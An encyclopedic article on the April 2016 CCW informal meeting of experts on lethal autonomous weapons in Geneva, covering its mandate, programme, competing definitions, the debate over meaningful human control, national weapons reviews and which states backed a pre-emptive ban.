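# The 2016 CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Its Recommendations

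## How the meeting came about and how it was organised

From 11 to 15 April 2016, delegations from 94 states met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention. This was the third informal meeting of experts on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the first to agree recommendations. The main recommendation was that the treaty's members might set up a formal working body, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), at a conference that December. They did so, and according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 and told it to adhere to the recommendations.

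The fullest account of the week is Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that came to Geneva to argue for a ban. Her report is not neutral, and it contains a few errors that can be corrected from the UN's programme and speaker log.

### The treaty and its procedure

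The CCW dates from 1980 and came into force in December 1983. The Convention itself contains only general provisions. The rules on particular weapons are all in protocols attached to it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *CCW Meeting Takes Forward Mandate on Laws and Paves the Way* (2015). In 2016 the protocols covered five subjects: weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the treaty is called a High Contracting Party, or party for short, and need not accept every protocol.

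The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is especially important in arguments about LAWS. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2016), published six days before the meeting, cited it as a case where states banned a weapon before anyone had acquired or used it.

CCW parties decide by consensus, so any government can block a proposal by objecting, or refuse to let it pass until its wording is weakened. The parties meet every year to settle the next year's work. About every five years they also hold a larger Review Conference to examine how the treaty is working and consider amendments and new protocols. The first four took place in 1996, 2001, 2006 and 2011, and the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gives the dates of the fifth as 12 to 16 December 2016.

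The usual explanation for discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW is that the treaty covers weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, and the central worry about LAWS was whether they could distinguish civilians from combatants and keep harm proportionate. Boulanin (2016) gives this explanation in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*. The British NGO Article 36 made a more historical argument in its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016*. It recalled that states created the CCW partly because they expected national legal checks on new weapons to prevent only some problems, and wanted a forum where they could ban or restrict weapons together.

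### From discussion to recommendations

The subject first came up at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on lethal autonomous weapons. That November the CCW parties agreed by consensus to start discussing them. Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired a four-day meeting in May 2014. An earlier *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) described it as the first multilateral meeting on the weapons. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired a second meeting, which lasted five days, in April 2015.

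At both meetings, invited experts gave presentations on technology, law, ethics and security, and delegations commented. Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted nine days of structured discussion by early 2016. He found that most governments were still trying to understand the issues. Those that already had a position mostly kept to it or built on it in 2015, sometimes widening the gap between camps.

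Neither meeting had the power to make recommendations. The 2015 mandate, which UNODA reproduces, provided only for a report by the chair, written on his or her own responsibility and "objectively reflecting the discussions held".

The parties discussed what to do next at their annual meeting in Geneva on 12 and 13 November 2015. Nearly all wanted the talks to continue, but they disagreed about the form. Boulanin names Germany, Ireland, Poland and Switzerland as supporters of a GGE in 2016, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States as the main states that thought it premature. The second group preferred to renew the existing mandate and negotiate over a GGE at the Review Conference. *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, adds Austria, China, Mexico, the Netherlands and several others to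 the states asking for more formal talks. Russia opposed an official format, arguing that delegates were dealing with "virtual technology that does not have any operating models".

Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who chaired the annual meeting, secured a compromise on 13 November. The experts would hold one more informal meeting, of up to five days, and the chair would again report on it. The one addition was a sentence allowing the experts to "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference to consider.

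Aryasinha called this a "stepping up of the mandate" and spoke of "requesting" states to agree on recommendations. That overstated the text, which used the word "may", so the April meeting could have ended without recommendations and not breached its mandate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had asked for two to four weeks of formal work, was less enthusiastic. Its *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015) accepted that the sentence was an improvement, since it implied work towards a concrete outcome, but criticised the CCW's habit of going slow and aiming low. The Campaign also complained that, on the same day, the chair had asked NGOs to leave an informal consultation after the United Kingdom objected to their presence. No other state backed the objection, and Mexico stated in plenary that the episode set no precedent.

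The mandate required Biontino to produce two texts. The first was a report in his personal capacity. Because it was his own, he could record disagreements as he saw them and no state could veto a sentence, but it also committed nobody. In the United Nations document, the Review Conference later "takes note" of the report as submitted by the chair under his own responsibility. The second text was a set of recommendations that needed the assent of every party, which made them harder to write and gave them more weight. They still did not bind the Review Conference. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), an account by two people who attended, one of them an invited expert, describes the result as a non-binding recommendation.

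### Preparation, programme and participants

Before the meeting, Biontino circulated a draft agenda, a list of speakers and a "food for thought" paper setting out the issues he wanted the meeting to cover. He also asked governments to send in papers on their own policies, but only Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland did. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contributed a working paper for the first time, drawing on a meeting it had held with 20 states in March (ICRC 2016). That same week, the German Foreign Office and a research institute ran a workshop in Berlin on how to define autonomy.

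In December 2015 the Campaign's representatives also lobbied Biontino, asking that "meaningful human control", the standard they favoured for the human role in an attack, run through every session. The term appears in only one session of the final programme, on Tuesday afternoon.

Biontino relied on eight ambassadors, called "friends of the chair", to run the sessions, and each presided over a half-day. He had used the same arrangement in 2015. France and Colombia were new to the group. Aryasinha, who had brokered the mandate, chaired the last session on security. The table follows the official programme of 7 April, which UNODA holds.

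| Session | Chair | Main topics | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday morning: general debate | Biontino (Germany) | National policies; how the CCW could deal with LAWS | – |
| Monday afternoon: mapping autonomy | Guitton (France) | Civilian and military developments; transparency | 6 |
| Tuesday morning: working definition | Kim (South Korea) | Critical functions, autonomy, predictability | 4 |
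| Tuesday afternoon: working definition | Londoño Soto (Colombia) | Indicators, meaningful human control, human judgment | 4 |
| Wednesday morning: international humanitarian law | Schmid (Switzerland) | National legal reviews of new weapons | 4 |
| Wednesday afternoon: international humanitarian law | Kairamo (Finland) | Accountability, transparency, testing | 4 |
| Thursday morning: human rights and ethics | Maurás (Chile) | Different scenarios; social acceptance | 4 |
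| Thursday afternoon: security | Stevens (Sierra Leone) | Regional and global destabilisation | 4 |
| Friday morning: security | Aryasinha (Sri Lanka) | Proliferation; military value and risks | 4 |
| Friday, from noon: conclusion | Biontino (Germany) | Summaries, recommendations, chair's report | – |

Attendance was high for an informal meeting and had risen each year, from 87 states in 2014 to 90 in 2015 and 94 in 2016. Of the 94, Wareham counts 82 parties to the CCW, one state that had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and 11 that had done neither. The 82 were about two-thirds of the membership, not more than three-quarters as she writes, because the CCW had 122 parties during the meeting. Lesotho became the 123rd on 26 April. The one signatory must have been Egypt, which spoke several times during the week and was one of only five states that had signed but not ratified. As a non-party,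 Egypt could argue for a ban but could not block a text. UN agencies, the ICRC and about 40 campaigners also attended.

The number of invited experts grew from 18 in 2014 to 30 in 2015 and 34 in 2016, faster than the number of states. All 18 experts in 2014 were men, and the Campaign pressed the organisers to include women. It put the share of women in 2016 at 42 per cent, but Wareham lists only twelve by name, which is 35 per cent of the 34 experts.

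Before the meeting, the Campaign had worried that so many presentations would leave governments too little time to speak, and the first afternoon supports that concern. The general debate, in which 35 states spoke over the day, overran its morning slot and delayed the mapping session until about 15:45, according to the UN's speaker log, UNOG's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). The six experts then spoke for about 84 minutes, including replies, while the nine states that took part spoke for about 18 minutes in total. Other sessions went differently. On Wednesday morning, for example, 22 states spoke in the session on weapons reviews.

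In the general debate, the US delegation described the week's purpose modestly, as understanding complex issues better and identifying recommendations for "possible future work" (Meier, 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*).

### Mapping autonomy

Biontino put the mapping session first so that the later debates would start from actual technology. Boulanin, writing beforehand, hoped it would give delegations a "reality check" on what autonomous systems could do at the time and in the foreseeable future. He also spoke at the session, presenting a project that SIPRI had launched in February 2016. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* describes the project as an effort to support states in their thinking and make the CCW discussions more concrete. It was only two months old in April, so he presented a research plan more than findings.

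Heather Roff, of the University of Oxford and Arizona State University, surveyed existing military technology and gave examples of autonomy in "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets rather than, for example, navigating. Markus Höpflinger, from the Swiss defence procurement agency, discussed teams of humans and machines, mobility, swarms and endurance. David Hyunchul Shim, a South Korean aerospace engineer, covered the international spread of drones. Leon Kester, of a Dutch applied-research organisation, discussed systems that learn and adapt themselves, and the role that leaves for humans.

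Didier Danet, of the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, then set three criteria for a LAWS: it must be able to move freely, target and fire a lethal weapon, and operate with total autonomy.

The questions afterwards moved away from mapping. Algeria asked whether machines could exercise judgment as circumstances changed. China said that the experts called such systems safe by design, while others, including Stephen Hawking, warned that artificial intelligence might end the human race. Japan asked why anyone would need a weapon that its commanders might lose control of. Wareham's account lists six states as speakers in this discussion, and the UN log adds Canada, France and India.

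### "LAWS do not exist"

Wareham lists sixteen governments that affirmed during the week that the weapons under discussion did not yet exist, though they agreed on little else. They include the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom, but also Ecuador, Egypt and Mexico, which wanted a ban. Spain added that it had no intention of acquiring any. Roele (2016) writes in *CCW Report* that Biontino kept to the same premise when he presented his report to a preparatory meeting in September.

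Russia had already cited the fact that LAWS did not yet exist in November as a reason to hold back. In the mapping session, Egypt used the same fact to argue for a ban. If everyone agreed that LAWS did not exist, its delegate asked, what was so difficult about banning them before they did? Egypt also saw a contradiction in governments having national policies to regulate weapons they did not have. This second argument is weaker, since a government may sensibly write rules for a weapon it does not have, and a ban in advance would itself be such a rule. The first is harder to dismiss, because the CCW had already banned blinding lasers in advance.

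Boulanin offers a reply to Egypt, although he did not write it as one. A blinding laser is a fairly definite thing, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, or into a network of them, for many different tasks. This makes it much less clear what a ban would cover. The difficulty is real, but it concerns scope and would remain after the first LAWS had appeared.

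The claim that no lethal autonomous weapons yet existed is also open to doubt, because, as Boulanin notes, the answer depends on the definition. In November 2015 the United States had said that the term did not refer to remotely piloted drones, precision-guided munitions or defensive systems, which excludes most of the likely candidates. Under the definition that the ICRC and some states and NGOs used, a few weapons already in service could count as autonomous. Boulanin's examples are the Brimstone "fire-and-forget" missile and the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. He explains that these had caused little alarm because armed forces used them mainly in simple or predictable settings, for defence or against objects. The Phalanx is fixed to a deck, so it fails Danet's test of free movement, but it would count as autonomous under a test based only on who or what selects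 and attacks the target.

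## The debate over definitions and human control

If a treaty banned or restricted LAWS, its definition of them would decide whether it covered existing weapons such as the Phalanx. A narrow definition could exclude every weapon then in service, while a broad one could include guns and missiles that navies had relied on for decades. Biontino gave the subject all of Tuesday, 12 April, but that was not enough time. The UNOG speaker log shows that states were still discussing the morning's presentations on definitions until about 16:00, so the four experts on human control started roughly an hour into the afternoon session.

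### Whether to define LAWS yet

Definitions took up more of the week's discussion than any other issue, according to Just Security, and the argument was mostly about whether to define autonomy at all. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016), an attendee's essay broadly sympathetic to the French position, describes two camps. One insisted on a definition before any discussion, which NGOs in particular suspected was a stalling tactic. The other was willing to leave the definition until later. China said that "first, we must know what autonomy means", while Canada did not find it useful to debate the meaning of autonomy out of context.

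Gro Nystuen, an invited expert from Norway, made the best argument for the second camp. According to Wareham, she said that treaties do not exhaustively define every category of weapon they regulate, and that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end. Settling them earlier is hard because a government may accept a broad definition for a light rule, such as a duty to share information, but insist on a narrow one for a ban.

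Jeangène Vilmer agrees that treaty history supports a gradual approach but doubts that it helps much with LAWS. He follows Brazil in noting that these weapons did not yet exist. He argues that earlier negotiators could manage without a precise definition because the weapons had been around for decades and everyone knew their effects. Blinding lasers are an exception, but they have a distinctive effect, whereas a missile that selects its own target may injure people in the same way as one that a human aimed.

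The United States took a middle position. Meier told the meeting that it needed no definition at this stage, only a clearer common understanding of its scope. He complained that some delegations seemed to mean machines capable of self-learning, while others described LAWS so broadly that they included rudimentary computer-enabled weapons. He then narrowed the scope considerably himself by excluding existing weapons, which supplied a large part of a definition. The United States had done much the same in November, but this time Meier justified the exclusion by noting that the mandate referred to "emerging technologies".

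India declined to offer a definition and called the proposed ones "self-serving" attempts to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. It wanted states to agree on the scope of the discussion first and then derive a definition from the CCW's purposes. In the afternoon it added that the treaty had two purposes, prevention and regulation, and that it was unclear which applied. Nystuen made a similar point, but India drew a more suspicious conclusion from it.

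According to Jeangène Vilmer, the camps eventually agreed that a final, exhaustive definition was impossible for now, but that states should use a provisional working definition to move the discussion forward.

### The definitions on offer

Wareham counts a record ten states that gave detailed statements on definitions in Tuesday's first session, though she lists only nine. The United Kingdom gave the most demanding definition. It said a fully autonomous lethal weapon would be able to understand "higher level intent and direction" and act on it, because it would grasp exactly what a commander wants and why. The weapon would have a sophisticated perception of its surroundings and would decide to take or abort an action without human oversight, although a human might still be present. The delegation added that existing highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion.

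To meet this test, a machine would need to understand orders about as well as a junior officer does. In *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will that favours a ban, Acheson (2016) complained that some states had made their definitions "so futuristic as to be implausible", so that no weapon they might develop would ever meet them. The British delegation also argued that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define", although it had just given a detailed definition itself. It presumably meant that states shared no definition.

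France described a weapon that moves through its environment unaided, adapts to it, selects a target and fires lethal munitions without any human intervention or approval. It would have no link with the chain of command. Because it would learn as its surroundings changed, France noted, "it won't be entirely predictable". This definition excludes remotely operated, supervised and merely automatic weapons. Jeangène Vilmer calls it very precise and therefore restrictive. He also reports that France thought such weapons might never exist, since commanders need to know what is happening and to keep operational control. Italy similarly described a weapon that would adapt to changing environments "regardless of pre-programming".

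Switzerland's paper defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can perform tasks governed by international humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human" when armed forces use force, especially when they choose targets. This law governs conduct in armed conflict, and one such task is distinguishing combatants from civilians. The definition includes machines that do only some of the work, and it does not require a weapon to move, learn or understand anything.

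The Swiss also questioned the word "lethal", because armed forces can use autonomous weapons against property too. Egypt, Ireland and the ICRC agreed that lethality should not be part of the definition. Jeangène Vilmer sees a calculated strategy to bring in police weapons and so help move the subject to the Human Rights Council, where a ban might have better prospects. That may explain some of the support for dropping the word, but not Switzerland's, since it called a ban premature. The Swiss reason is also sound, because IHL protects homes and hospitals as well as people.

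Richard Moyes of Article 36 defined LAWS most briefly, as "weapons systems with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control". Poland also preferred to define LAWS by reference to meaningful human control, and Japan described them as lacking it when they identify a target and decide to attack. This wording makes the definition almost the same as the campaigners' proposed rule, because anyone who agrees that weapons must remain under meaningful human control has already agreed that LAWS, so defined, are unacceptable. India's complaint therefore has some merit against both sides, since the British definition excludes existing weapons and Moyes's prejudges whether LAWS are acceptable.

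Several speakers preferred to start from the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Chris Jenks, an invited expert, called attempts to quantify levels of autonomy "unhelpful" and asked what was worrying about a weapon that could refuel, navigate or repair itself. Anja Dahlmann, from Germany, was more hopeful about measurement and suggested combining quantitative indicators of risk with a qualitative standard such as meaningful human control. Pakistan defined autonomy as the ability to select targets, and New Zealand added tracking to the list of functions. Lucy Suchman, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, limited her definition to systems that identify and select human targets and initiate violence against them under machine control.

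The US Defense Department had used the same approach in its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Acheson presents this as the American definition of LAWS, but Meier had just said the meeting did not need a definition, and the policy governs the department's own weapons.

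China and Russia offered no definition. China said one was difficult to find and asked whether states could agree on one that covered a system's functions, characteristics, effectiveness, targets and scenarios of use. Russia called the matter "complex" and asked what "meaningful human control" and "lethality" meant, but it called the Swiss working definition "interesting" and recommended discussing it.

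### The Harpy as a test case

Acheson cites Israel's Harpy drone as a sign that LAWS were not so distant. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its operators set the search area and launch it. It then scans for radar signals, and when it detects one that matches its stored list, it dives at the transmitter and explodes without a human approving that particular target.

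The table applies the definitions to this weapon. The answers are an interpretation of the wordings and not positions that any delegation took.

| Definition | Does it cover the Harpy? | Deciding point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | No | It matches signals and has no grasp of a commander's intent |
| France | Probably not | It flies and strikes alone, but does not learn |
| Switzerland | Yes | It takes over part of the targeting work, and the target can be property |
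| Critical functions (Pakistan, US policy) | Yes | It selects and attacks a target after launch |
| Suchman | Probably not | It aims at radars, even if their crews die |
| Moyes | Depends on the attack | How much the commander knows and can still influence |

The French answer is the least certain. The Harpy meets most of the French criteria once it is in the air, and a later model with learning software might meet all of them while looking the same. Jeangène Vilmer similarly argues that a remotely piloted Reaper, an American drone, would differ from an autonomous one in its software, not its casing, so other states would struggle to tell which they were facing.

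The same weapon can meet Moyes's definition in one use but not in another. A commander who launches a Harpy for twenty minutes over empty desert, where fresh intelligence shows only enemy air-defence radars, knows fairly well what it will hit. If the Harpy instead searches for several hours around a city, an enemy crew could park a mobile radar beside a hospital after the launch, and the Harpy could not recognise the hospital. The second attack looks much more like one without meaningful human control. Moyes's definition reflects this difference and the others do not, but it would be awkward in a treaty that banned making or owning a type of weapon, because whether a weapon meets the definition depends on how people use it.

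The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), expressly applies to "guided munitions that can independently select and discriminate targets", which describes the Harpy well. But under Meier's statement for the United States, the Harpy cannot be a LAWS because it already exists.

### Meaningful human control

Biontino opened the week by describing a shared perception that humans should not delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention". Most states went further and embraced the phrase "meaningful human control", according to Just Security, but they did not agree on how much control the law required or what kind. Support for the phrase extended well beyond the states that wanted a ban. The Netherlands said in a single statement that it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control and that it could not support a moratorium.

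The most careful attempt to explain what "meaningful human control" means was a briefing paper for delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It starts from the premises that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. Meaningful control must therefore involve more than a human presence.

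Moyes gave the meeting four elements, which the paper spells out:

- **Predictable and reliable technology.** The weapon should behave as expected within known limits, and a malfunction should not turn into a catastrophe. The paper adds that operators should be able to find out what goals the system was pursuing and why it acted as it did.
- **Accurate information.** The user should understand the outcome sought, how the weapon works and the context in which it will operate.
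- **Timely human judgment and action.** A person should start the attack while the information is still relevant, and there should be some way to intervene afterwards.
- **Accountability.** Identifiable people should answer for the result, and should know beforehand that they will.

A commander would have to meet this standard in each attack. Roff and Moyes use "attack" in its IHL sense, which is distinct from operational or strategic planning, so a general's approval of a campaign would not be enough. To use the Harpy, the commander would need to know which radars were likely to be transmitting and what was near them, and would have to keep the search short enough for that information to stay accurate. The requirement that a human be able to intervene is harder to meet if nobody can recall the weapon.

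The paper defines this last point loosely. It allows the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and says that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. If one machine can check another, it is unclear why the result should count as human control. Roff and Moyes admit that "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to work out the content, and that where to draw the line will be a political choice. They also leave open whether the control applies to the weapon or to the wider situation, how much of it engineers can program in, and how far current military practice should set the standard.

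Evidence about current practice would help answer that last question. The ICRC asked states to explain how humans controlled the systems they had already deployed, but Jeangène Vilmer thinks the most advanced military powers would be unlikely to share precise details of systems such as their missile defences.

Meier called the phrase "meaningful human control" subjective and difficult to understand. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said that the phrase offered an approach but no answer to the technological, legal and moral requirements. On Friday Jai Galliott, an expert from Australia, argued that humans could keep meaningful control even if they took no part in the decision to use lethal force. Campaigners used the phrase to mean nearly the opposite, so the criticism that it is vague seems fair.

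France raised a different objection, that the phrase was contradictory as well as vague, because a weapon under meaningful human control would not be autonomous. Moyes could accept this, since he wanted meaningful control over all weapons and his definition reserves the name LAWS for those that operate without it. The contradiction arises only if someone proposes a fully autonomous weapon that is also under meaningful control.

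### Judgment, partnership and the targeting process

The American alternative was "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2012 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force. Meier explained that the relationship between human and machine covers a weapon's whole development and use, not just the decision to engage a target. The US delegation addressed the subject again on Tuesday afternoon, speaking for almost ten minutes in the longest statement by any state in that session. According to Acheson, it argued that there was no "one size fits all" standard and that states needed "flexible policy standards".

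There is a reasonable case for flexibility. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and requiring a sailor to approve each shot could cause delay without adding much thought. A commander could exercise better judgment earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system on and what it may fire at. In a strike on a town, with more time and more civilians, the appropriate level would presumably be higher, but the standard does not specify how much higher. Acheson could not see where the United States would draw the boundary for an individual attack, and Jeangène Vilmer, who has little sympathy for the campaigners' phrase, found "appropriate" fairly vague and subjective too.

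The phrase still lacked a clear definition in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would codify it and add requirements such as human supervision and a way to stop the weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had also ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

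The United Kingdom spoke of "an evolving intelligent partnership between operators and computers". Just Security describes this as a new idea at the meeting, with humans at the center and autonomous systems supporting them. British commanders would remain responsible, but the phrase does not identify any decision they must make themselves. Dan Saxon, another of Tuesday's experts, also gave priority to human-machine teamwork. He said governments were already working on swarms and asked how far the technology could go before the idea of teamwork became meaningless.

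New Zealand was less concerned about wording. It wanted states to retain human control over the critical functions, "whether it is understood as meaningful, appropriate or effective". Biontino later looked for common ground in a similar way, with the phrase "appropriate human involvement".

Merel Ekelhof, a speaker from the Netherlands, thought delegates were looking at too small a part of the process. She said armed forces use weapons within a targeting process that gives humans many opportunities to shape a decision. France similarly argued that even if LAWS were fully autonomous after activation, commanders would already have judged the likely presence of civilians, the expected military advantage, the conditions in the area and the weapon's limitations. On this view, a commander who launched a Harpy after careful planning would have exercised a good deal of control, even though nobody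 chose which radar it would attack.

This usefully corrects the image of a machine acting entirely alone, but it can also make the test of human control too easy to pass. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that humans are always in control of LAWS because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. By that standard, no weapon could fail the test. Ekelhof did not go so far, and told the meeting that it needed to draw a line between meaningful human control and what falls short of it. Deveraux also wants firmer guidance, and criticises US policy for not telling commanders what they must do before they activate such a weapon. Roff and Moyes differ over when humans must exercise control. They accept that design, training and planning matter, but still want human control in the individual attack, when the facts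 may have changed since the planners last looked.

Switzerland preferred to ask which legal tasks the machine would perform, and whether it could perform them lawfully. A commander considering a Harpy would have to ask who or what distinguishes military targets from civilian ones, who weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and who can call off the attack if circumstances change. A Harpy can recognise a radar signal but cannot weigh harm against advantage, so that task would remain with the commander. This approach is more concrete than asking whether control is "meaningful" or judgment "appropriate", but it does not settle how many of these tasks a state may hand over to a machine. The Swiss delegation thought it premature to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems and proposed a "compliance-based approach", which left open how a government would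 establish that a weapon could comply.

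## The debate over weapons reviews, a ban and security

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges the states that joined it to review whether each new weapon could comply with the law. Biontino wanted an in-depth discussion of these reviews on Wednesday, and the programme held by UNODA invited states to present their own procedures and suggest best practices. Nearly all the states that addressed the subject thought reviews essential, but they disagreed about whether reviews were enough or LAWS also needed a ban.

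### How a weapons review works

The article, as reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook, says a state must determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a ministry that buys a missile abroad has to review it too.

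Each state reviews its own weapons. A briefing paper for the meeting by Article 36, the NGO named after the provision, describes the known review bodies as small teams, mostly of lawyers. They first establish what the weapon does and how the armed forces intend to use it. They then check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon outright, and whether it would break general rules, such as those against indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering. Some states also consider human rights law or likely changes in the law. The reviewers judge the weapon by its normal, expected use. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* quotes, they need not foresee every possible misuse. States may keep the result secret, and no international body checks it.

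Autonomy makes legal review harder because it shifts some of the soldier's legal judgments to the weapon. Reviewers can test a rifle's accuracy and the wounds it causes, and leave the choice of target to whoever fires it. In its paper for the meeting, the ICRC argued that if a weapon selects the target, reviewers need "a very high level of confidence" that it can do so lawfully.

That confidence depends on reliability, meaning that the weapon resists malfunctions and hacking, and on predictability, meaning that its users can foresee what it will do where they use it. A Harpy could recognise enemy radars correctly in every test and still be unpredictable, because no test on a range can show what will be beside a radar several hours after launch. In its paper, the ICRC therefore considers the weapon's task, targets and surroundings, how far and how long it operates, whether it adapts, and whether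 a human can switch it off. A stationary missile-defence system with one task in an uncluttered area may be predictable enough to pass a review, but a mobile weapon with several tasks in a crowded area may not.

Speakers at the ICRC's expert meeting in March gave evidence from both ends of this range. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), one speaker described the C-RAM, a system that defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells. Lawyers reviewed it periodically, its computer received regular updates on civilian flight paths, and the speaker knew of no reported harm to civilians in 11 years. Another speaker cited the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had to tell civilians from combatants in a split second, and doubted that anyone could ever predict how a machine would behave in those conditions. This speaker added that a machine could wait longer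 than a soldier before firing, and that programmers could restrict its tasks.

Restricting a weapon's choice of target may not be enough either. A speaker in March imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it could attack but complete freedom over its route, which might do damage by driving through a village. Weapons that learn are another problem because they may change after the tests that reviewers relied on. The ICRC pointed out that states had no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons and had not settled how reliable or predictable the weapons must be. Boulanin writes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the tests are also expensive, which gives states a strong reason to share what they learn.

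### What states disclosed

The ICRC had sent states a questionnaire about their weapons review procedures, though not necessarily the results. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* lists eleven states that shared procedures and reports that many did so for the first time. Just Security names only six that explained or updated theirs. The lower count seems more accurate, since Russia, one of the eleven, said only that it strictly complied with its obligation.

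Germany, whose defence ministry has a permanent steering group for legal reviews, gave one of the fuller accounts and circulated a paper with examples. Belgium showed a presentation by its review commission. According to an earlier Belgian paper held by the United Nations, the commission advises the chief of defence. Sweden briefly described its experience, and the United Kingdom outlined five main areas that its reviewers consider. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has had a formal review system since 1947. It explained what a thorough review of autonomous functions should include and stressed that the weapon must be "sufficiently predictable and reliable". Israel described a reliable and predictable weapon as the "end goal". Wareham's summaries of these statements do not include the outcome of any review.

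Meier, speaking for the United States, proposed on Monday that the Review Conference start work on a non-binding document setting out the legal, technical, policy and operational best practices for reviewing LAWS or any other weapon that uses advanced technology. He called this an "interim step" while states worked out what LAWS were, and said that it would not endorse developing them. The U.S. Delegation to the CCW had already suggested in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2014) that such a set of practices be ready by the 2016 Review Conference.

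The Netherlands also proposed a guide to best practices, but wanted meaningful human control over autonomous weapons to be listed among them. That would have added a disputed standard to what the United States presented as a guide to procedure.

### Objections to relying on reviews

China saw some value in weapons reviews but criticised them as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" with failures and deficiencies. Brazil agreed, and questioned the relevance of Additional Protocol I to machines because it seems to have been written for actions by human beings. New Zealand asked whether states had the technical knowledge to tell if a weapon had broken the law.

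India spoke for more than twelve minutes, longer than any other state that morning, according to UNOG's speaker log. It noted that not all states conduct reviews, and asked those that did how many times they had rejected a weapon during study, during deployment or afterwards. This was a good question, because a review that never rejects anything may be only a formality. Wareham records no figure in reply. A low figure would not prove that reviews are a formality, since engineers may drop or change a doubtful design before the lawyers have to reject it. Article 36 had found no evidence that national reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service, but such evidence would be hard to find because so many results are secret.

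Article 36's main argument would hold even if every state reviewed its weapons conscientiously. Only the government considering LAWS would review them. It would not have to tell other states, and they would have no formal way to object, even though the weapons might affect them all. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process. Two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, because international law contained no agreed rule on how much human control a weapon needs, and best practices would not supply one. A review may also come after a ministry has decided to pursue a weapon, when a handful of lawyers could not easily reopen the question of what war should become.

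The NGO Article 36 supported keeping reviews but wanted the CCW to discuss them separately, for all weapons. It suggested borrowing from the regulation of medicines and pesticides, for example by reopening an approval automatically when new evidence of harm appears. Similarly, ICRC legal adviser Gilles Giacca told the meeting that reviews did not resolve the issue, and the ICRC described better national reviews and international limits as "mutually reinforcing" in its paper. The American proposal was compatible with this view in principle, but Article 36 worried that improving reviews would take years and draw effort away from a treaty.

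Under Switzerland's "compliance-based approach", which gave reviews a larger role, reviewers would check a weapon against international humanitarian law task by task. Canada called legal reviews "extremely important" and said they showed the "value and utility" of the Swiss approach. Reviewers could conclude that some weapons are unlawful, but only under existing law, so the approach does not address the objection that a machine should not choose human targets even if it does so accurately.

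### Existing law or a ban

By Wareham's count, 14 states supported a pre-emptive ban by the end of the week. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua were new supporters. The other nine were Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. The Campaign kept this list, and states could join it informally. Chile's representative, for example, told campaigners to "put us on the list". The United States, Russia, China, Israel, France and the United Kingdom were not on it. China repeated a proposal from 2015 to ban "certain evil weapons" in advance, but did not make clear which ones.

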